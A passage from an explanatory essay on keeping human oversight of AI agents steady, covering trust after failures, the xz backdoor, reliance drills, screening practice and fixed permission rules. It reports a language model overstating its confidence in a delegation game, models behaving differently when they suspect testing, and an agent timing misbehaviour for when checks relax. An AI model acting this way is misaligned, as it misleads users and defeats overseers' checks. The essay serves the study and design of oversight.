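Collin gave up control partly because of Tan's record, but he was also under pressure. From April 2022, people with no other known presence online complained that the project was moving too slowly, and some urged him to bring in a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that Tan might take on a bigger role. The Intercept found that some of the accounts that complained had encryption keys only days old when they first posted. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation told the outlet that the pattern fitted a network of fake accounts but might be a coincidence. If the accounts were fake, the attacker earned Collin's trust with good work and used the accounts to press him to grant autonomy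 sooner.

The backdoor also caused errors, which testers began to notice on 4 March. Four days later, Tan published a supposed fix, which the timeline's author calls an effective misdirection, and then replaced the malicious files with a version that didn't cause those errors. The errors could pass for ordinary bugs, which are common in new software and which a diligent maintainer fixes.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor because a program on his computer was using more processing power than it should. He warned others privately on 28 March, 34 days after Tan added it, and the news became public the next day. The backdoored version had reached test releases of some Linux systems by then. By early April, nobody had publicly established whether Tan was a state, a criminal group or a single programmer.

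The threat of losing Collin's trust could hardly have deterred this attacker. The name Jia Tan was disposable, and a working backdoor on many computers would have been worth more than the right to keep maintaining a compression program. In the inequality, G was enormous and v was close to zero.

The attack's timing may also have had little to do with when trust was highest. Other developers were preparing a change to Linux that would have blocked the attack, and Kevin Beaumont, whom the timeline cites, speculates that the attacker hurried because of it.

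### Harsh reactions to accidents and to choices

The reaction that best deters deliberate failures often leads to unnecessary checking after accidental ones. Suppose an honest agent fails by accident on one task in 100. The recency-weighted user turns approvals on for seven tasks after each failure, so she checks about 7% of its work. The user who counts each failure as 25 needs 394 successes before she turns approvals off again, and the agent will on average fail about four more times before it reaches that number, so she will check nearly everything it does indefinitely. This would deter most betrayals, but she loses most of the benefit of a good agent.

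If she suspects that the agent or its vendor chooses when it fails, she should work out how large a penalty would make betrayal unprofitable. If a betrayal brings the adversary $500 and each unchecked task is worth $10 to it, keeping approvals on for just over 50 tasks is enough. That is an over-correction under the counting rule but the right length for a deterrent, and 394 tasks would be too many even against this adversary. If she is wrong and the agent is honest but fails once in 100 tasks, she would still be checking at least a third of its work.

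Deterrence also works only if the adversary knows about the penalty and wants to regain the user's trust. If the user will never trust again, a vendor she has caught once has nothing to gain from treating her well. Levine (2021) describes such a trap, in which a player with a bad reputation behaves dishonestly and so keeps it. A lifetime ban may prevent the first betrayal, but once it is imposed, the vendor has no reason to avoid a second if the system can still do harm.

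A user who reacts harshly to failures is also the easiest for an adversary to push into abandoning a good system. After one visible failure, the user who counts it as 25 would lose hundreds of tasks' worth of useful autonomy. The user who hardly reacts is safe from this sabotage but easy to betray. No fixed level of harshness protects a user from both, so being able to tell deliberate failures from accidental ones helps a lot.

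### Telling a chosen failure from an accident

An adversary chooses when a failure happens, whereas accidents happen regardless of the stakes. Suppose an agent has failed once in 1,000 tasks, and the failure was on one of the ten high-stakes tasks. If an accident was equally likely on every task, it would have fallen on one of those ten only 1% of the time. Suppose also that the user had put the chance that an adversary controls the agent at 1%, and that such an adversary would certainly have struck on one of the ten. Bayes' rule now raises that chance to about 50%.

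But important tasks are often difficult. If each of the ten was ten times as likely to fail as an ordinary task, an accidental failure would have hit one of them about 9% of the time, and the chance of an adversary rises only to about 10%. The programmer's deleted folder therefore isn't suspicious merely because she needed it. Before the user accuses anyone, she needs to know how often honest systems fail at comparable tasks.

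An adversary can also use the possibility of accidents as cover. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse an agent that reports its confidence before each task and earns a fee whenever the user delegates. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is. They prove that in a two-round version of the game, an agent that maximises its fees never reports honestly in equilibrium. If the user believed every report, a failure after a confident one would look like an honest mistake, so the agent could exaggerate without being suspected of lying.

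The agent can also keep failures out of its record. The user sees how the agent performs only when she delegates, so an agent that expects to fail can report low confidence and let her do the task herself. Honest agents do this too, which makes confidence reports useful. But a strategic agent may also report low confidence on a task it expects to do well, if this protects its reputation. According to the researchers, underreporting confidence this way makes sense only when the user believes most agents are dishonest.

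Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that this way of reporting would eliminate 68% of what users could gain from delegating. About 71% of that loss would remain even for a user who knew exactly how the model reports, because the user could no longer tell from its reports which tasks it can do.

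The model did not manage its reputation very precisely. It exaggerated more when the game gave more weight to the current fee. The theory predicts this when a reputation is fragile, but the model did the same when its reputation was secure. It also bluffed less than the theory predicts when bluffing every time would have been the best strategy. The researchers suggest that it underestimated both how willing users were to delegate and how safe its reputation was.

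This experiment is about exaggerated confidence, not deliberate failure, in a game where exaggeration earned fees. No documented case shows an AI timing its failures to exploit people's tendency to give recent events more weight. METR's account of the attack on Hugging Face does not describe the agents building anyone's trust first.

Some AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so a clean record from testing is weaker evidence about tasks the model believes are real. The model need not be planning to betray anyone for this to happen. But a user who sees only the clean record has the same problem as the receivers in round five, because the successes she has counted came from situations that may differ from the one that matters most.

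## Ways to keep oversight steady

If failures come at random, a user who checks closely after each one and then relaxes will be unprepared for nearly all of them. Suppose an agent fails once in 500 tasks, independently each time. The user checks closely for 14 tasks after a failure, which is how long the recency-weighted user needed to regain her trust. She will then be checking when a failure arrives only if another one came within the previous 14 tasks:

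share of failures that arrive after checking has relaxed = (1 − 1/500)^14 = 0.972

About 97% of failures therefore happen when she has stopped checking. She checks 2.8% of tasks and could catch 2.8% of failures, no better than if she chose tasks at random. To be checking when half the failures happen, she would have to keep checking for about 346 tasks after each failure.

Brief vigilance works much better if failures cluster. Suppose they come in bursts of five consecutive tasks, with one burst every 2,500 tasks, so that the average rate is still 1 in 500. She is then checking during the last four failures of each burst, which make up 80% of all failures, even though she checks less than 1% of all tasks. But the failures in a cluster have to be close together. If a fault makes the agent fail on one task in 50 until someone repairs it, only about a quarter of the later failures come within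 14 tasks of the previous one.

A failure can also make a user more suspicious without making her better at spotting errors. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, separate the two with a standard measure of detection:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good work wrongly rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of good work has a d′ of 1.645. If she becomes more suspicious and rejects 20% of good work, her d′ stays the same, but she catches 79% of errors because she rejects more of everything. That may be worthwhile for an afternoon, but few people would tolerate four times as many false alarms for long.

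### Practising on failures

One remedy is to let people see failures in training, where the failures can't do harm. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with 23 engineering students and the simulated spacecraft that the Berlin group also used in later experiments. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. All the students heard in training that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten training faults.

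In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When it missed another fault three faults later, the shares were 22% and 18%. By then the warned students had learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from training. Failure training therefore helped students avoid roughly one missed fault, which matters a lot if the first miss could be a disaster and little if it means losing a file that has a backup.

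The training did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students acted on it, with almost no difference between the two groups. Bahner and colleagues report the reverse from an earlier experiment, where students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful while the aid reported nothing. A programmer who has practised catching bad deletions may therefore be no better at noticing that her agent is about to publish a password. Training has to cover every important kind of failure, but it can't cover those nobody has thought of.

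These groups were small and were tested straight after the training. In the 2010 experiment with the same simulator, students who had seen an early failure still checked more two hours later, but this doesn't show whether the effect would last a month. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. That is compatible with the results above, because training can reduce the number of missed faults without eliminating them.

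People also lose skill when automation does the routine work. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain part of the fall. In Gan and Gan's own simulation, an organization with a very good automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works. It has no reason to keep its staff in practice, so it catches only 21.5% when the checker first breaks down. With a worse checker, it would catch 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first breaks down.

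Nuclear regulators require practice on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. According to Gan and Gan, American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status, and they rehearse specified emergencies every year. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. A company could set similar requirements for people who oversee AI agents, although meeting them would take up some of the time the agents save.

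### Planting errors in real work

Airports keep screeners in practice on the job with threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns immediately whether she caught it, and the system records the result. Screeners see threat images more often, which should weaken the rare-target effect, and they get feedback they would otherwise almost never get.

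Planted threats work less well if people can recognise them as fakes. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 professional screeners on images that included planted threats from a European airport. In about one planted image in six, the threat was poorly aligned with the things around it, such as a bomb at an odd angle in a tray of neatly placed belongings. Screeners found these threats more easily. The paper estimates that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% without them instead of 11.7%, so these threats made the screeners look only slightly better than they were.

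The experiment tested how well planted threats measure detection. It did not compare screeners who had worked with the system to those who hadn't, so it can't show how much the system improves their detection of real bombs. Riz à Porta and colleagues also point out that screeners who learn to look for signs of a fake might miss a real threat. A programmer could likewise learn to look for signs of a fake if every planted command were unrelated to her project. Planted commands should therefore resemble mistakes that real agents have made on similar work.

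Managers who use these scores can over-correct too. An average screener, who misses 11.7% of planted threats, has about an 8% chance of missing none out of 20 and about the same chance of missing five or more. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining enough data before judging anyone, and drawing the threats from a large and representative collection. Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases leave a reviewer's d′ uncertain by about half a unit in either direction. Such an estimate also covers only the kinds of error the organization chose to plant.

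*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting errors in AI output. An organization first chooses a mistake that a competent person would catch, then assesses what could go wrong if someone acts on it. It runs the drill, checks for harm afterwards, and helps the people who missed the mistake, starting with a simple warning. In the paper's example, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients and inserts a small medical error into one in every 1,000. If the doctor tries to send an email with a planted error, the email system blocks it.

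One drill in every 1,000 emails is probably too few to keep anyone alert. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would meet about one drill a month, and players of the luggage game missed most of the items that were that rare. A hospital could use drills at this rate to measure how well its doctors check as a group, but would learn little about any one doctor. More frequent drills would take more of the doctors' time and could make them anxious. Hunter and colleagues warn that some doctors might also switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They rule out live drills altogether where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons.

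Drills can also cause the swings they are meant to prevent. A planted error is no evidence about the AI's reliability, so a doctor who misses one should check more carefully but think no worse of the AI. Hunter and colleagues suggest explaining this to her afterwards. They also outline, but did not run, a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. If the drilled students then did worse than those who had AI without drills, they might have become too sceptical of the AI.

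Anthropic's experiment shows that planting commands to test oversight is practical for coding agents. The experiment changed only the text of the prompt, so approving a planted command never ran anything dangerous. But it was designed to measure the testers' attention, not to improve it.

### Help that changes with the user's trust

An AI assistant could instead try to counteract each swing in trust as it happens. Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors accepted more wrong diagnoses when their trust was high. They tested this approach on the doctors' task and on science questions for people outside medicine. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every case. When the rating was below 5, the assistant added a short explanation supporting its next answer. When it was above 8, the assistant gave reasons why its answer might be wrong.

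When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38%, depending on the task. When trust was high, the counter-arguments reduced it by 19% to 36% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%. Inappropriate reliance combines the share of correct advice people rejected with the share of wrong advice they accepted. The figures exclude cases where the person and the assistant agreed from the start, and the gains across all the remaining cases were smaller.

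Sixty people then answered science questions with help from a real language model, Llama 3.1. The table shows the results when trust was low or high.

| | Same help throughout | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Explanations helped less when the assistant gave them every time, and in the medical task constant supporting explanations made decisions worse. When trust was high, people also relied on the advice more appropriately if they had to wait ten seconds before they could accept it.

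The main obstacle is that the assistant has to know how much the user trusts it. In these experiments it knew because people reported their trust after each case, which nobody would do for every step of a coding agent's work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer the ratings from the assistant's record instead, using measures such as its accuracy over the last five cases or a running average that favoured recent results. The best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with the reported ratings. No method scored above 0.5 in detecting moments of low or high trust, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. An assistant that relied on such guesses would often argue against its own answers when the user already doubted them.

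The method also treats a very high rating as a problem even if the assistant has earned it. Anyone who can measure trust can also inflate it, so a vendor that wants people to use its agent more could show the supporting explanations and leave out the counter-arguments. One of the conditions came close to this by displaying a message that the AI was thinking when it was doing no extra reasoning. The message did not help, but a more convincing one might. Srinivasan and Thomason reject such manipulation and recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. An employer could go further by setting the thresholds itself and judging the feature by how many wrong answers its staff accept, since a feature that only raises trust would fail that test.

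### Permissions fixed in advance

Unlike these remedies, a rule can stop a user from changing an agent's permissions on a bad afternoon, if it sets the checks for each action by how much harm the action could do and whether anyone could undo it. The programmer might adopt a rule like this one.

| What the agent wants to do | Check |
|---|---|
| Change a file that has a saved copy | She reviews the finished work |
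| Delete a file without a copy | She approves each deletion |
| Email customers or change the live database | She approves each action, with the likely effects in front of her |
| Send passwords or private code outside the company | Never allowed |

If one task in 50 involves an action that a user has to approve, she checks 2% of tasks. That is less work than checking 14 tasks after every failure, and she checks whenever the agent could do something she can't reverse.

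Parts of such rules already exist. Claude Code's automated reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The reviewer also receives information about which unsaved changes would be lost before a command that could discard them. Anthropic has graded past sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is a reversible change in the user's own workspace, 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. A company could use the same scale to set permissions in advance.

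The wording of a command often doesn't reveal its consequences. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a system that runs each command first and decides from the observed effects whether to approve it. The paper tests the system on dangerous tasks paired with safe ones that have the same request and command but call a harmless tool. The approach suits changes to files, which a computer can hold back until someone approves them, but it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

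How much autonomy an agent gets currently seems to depend more on its user than on its task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing and planning. For most kinds of action, developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving it without close review more often than other developers did.

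Knowing about failures was associated with less careful review. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers reported their own behavior at a single time, so the data can't show whether some became more careful after an incident and then relaxed again.

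Interviews with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggest that users often don't notice when their oversight lapses. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. Yet a "don't ask again" button treats them that way. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either clicked it for shell commands or used the setting that skips permission checks.

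### How much evidence should change a rule

A fixed rule still has to change when the agent gets better or worse, so users should decide in advance how much evidence would justify a change. After n tasks without a failure, a user can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks then takes about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure. One user doing 20 tasks a day would need 150 working days, but 100 colleagues working at that rate and pooling their records would reach 3,000 in a day and a half.

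Pooling records also makes it easier to tell bad luck from a real decline. A company that accepts a failure rate of 1 in 500 expects six failures in 3,000 tasks. At that rate, it would see 12 or more by chance only about 2% of the time. If it tightens permissions only when failures reach 12, one employee's deleted folder won't change everyone's settings. The employee can still restore her own approvals and use the pooled record to judge whether she has reason to keep them on.

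A rule of this kind may react too slowly when a vendor replaces the model. If an update raises the failure rate to 1 in 100, it takes about 1,200 tasks to reach 12 failures. The 100 colleagues would do that many in less than a day, but one user alone would need 60 working days. To deal with this, the company can calmly choose two strong reactions in advance. The rule can restore the original checks whenever the model changes, even if nothing has failed. It can also suspend a permission after any failure that nobody had listed as expected, until someone has explained it.

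The pooled record has to separate different kinds of work. If 99 colleagues use the agent to write tests and one uses it to change databases, their combined failure rate is a poor measure of how often it fails at changing databases. Companies also have to record what their agents do, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited agent actions. Sharing records between companies would provide more data, but it could expose private code and customer data.

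Even a very large record of success is weak evidence about a system that chooses when to fail. Limits based on how much harm an action could do still help, because they don't depend on the agent's record. Checks at random times also help. An agent that has learned that its user checks less carefully after 14 tasks can wait until the fifteenth to misbehave, but it can't plan around checks whose timing she hasn't chosen yet. It could still do damage through a series of small actions that are each permitted, so there is reason to review finished work as well as single steps.

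### Tests with people who supervise agents

Rules that users wrote themselves did badly in an experiment on supervising AI agents. In the experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised 18 actions in an agent's simulated working day, seven of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Some people decided whether to approve each action, some had an automated reviewer, and some first wrote four rules about what the agent could do. Among the 94 people assigned at random, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the overreach than those who decided on each action. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the true gap could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

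The rules sent most of the overreaching actions to the user for a decision. In the full sample of 113 people, rule-writers approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve each action. The two groups didn't see exactly the same requests, so writing rules may not have caused the difference. But people who have just written a rule may assume that it has dealt with the danger. The results are therefore stronger evidence against rules that prompt the user again than against rules that forbid an action outright.

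In the simulated day, people who approved each action refused 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks were different, but bad actions were also much more common in the simulated day, where more than a third of the actions were overreach. Each tester saw only one dangerous command among many harmless ones. We would expect this gap from the rare-target effect, and it suggests that a short test full of bad actions makes human approval look more effective than it is in daily work.

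*When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation at chosen points during a task with a single confirmation at the end. It used simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played a cooking game. According to Salerno and colleagues, the 48 participants preferred the checks during the task. Such checks also limit how much work an early mistake can spoil, though they interrupt the user more often.

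The evidence for the other remedies comes from people in roles other than supervising agents, such as students monitoring a simulated spacecraft, baggage screeners, and people who received advice but made every decision themselves. Anthropic's experiment would be easy to adapt for people who supervise agents. One group of programmers could practise on planted commands with immediate feedback while another worked as usual. Weeks later, both groups would see a dangerous command of a kind neither had practised on.
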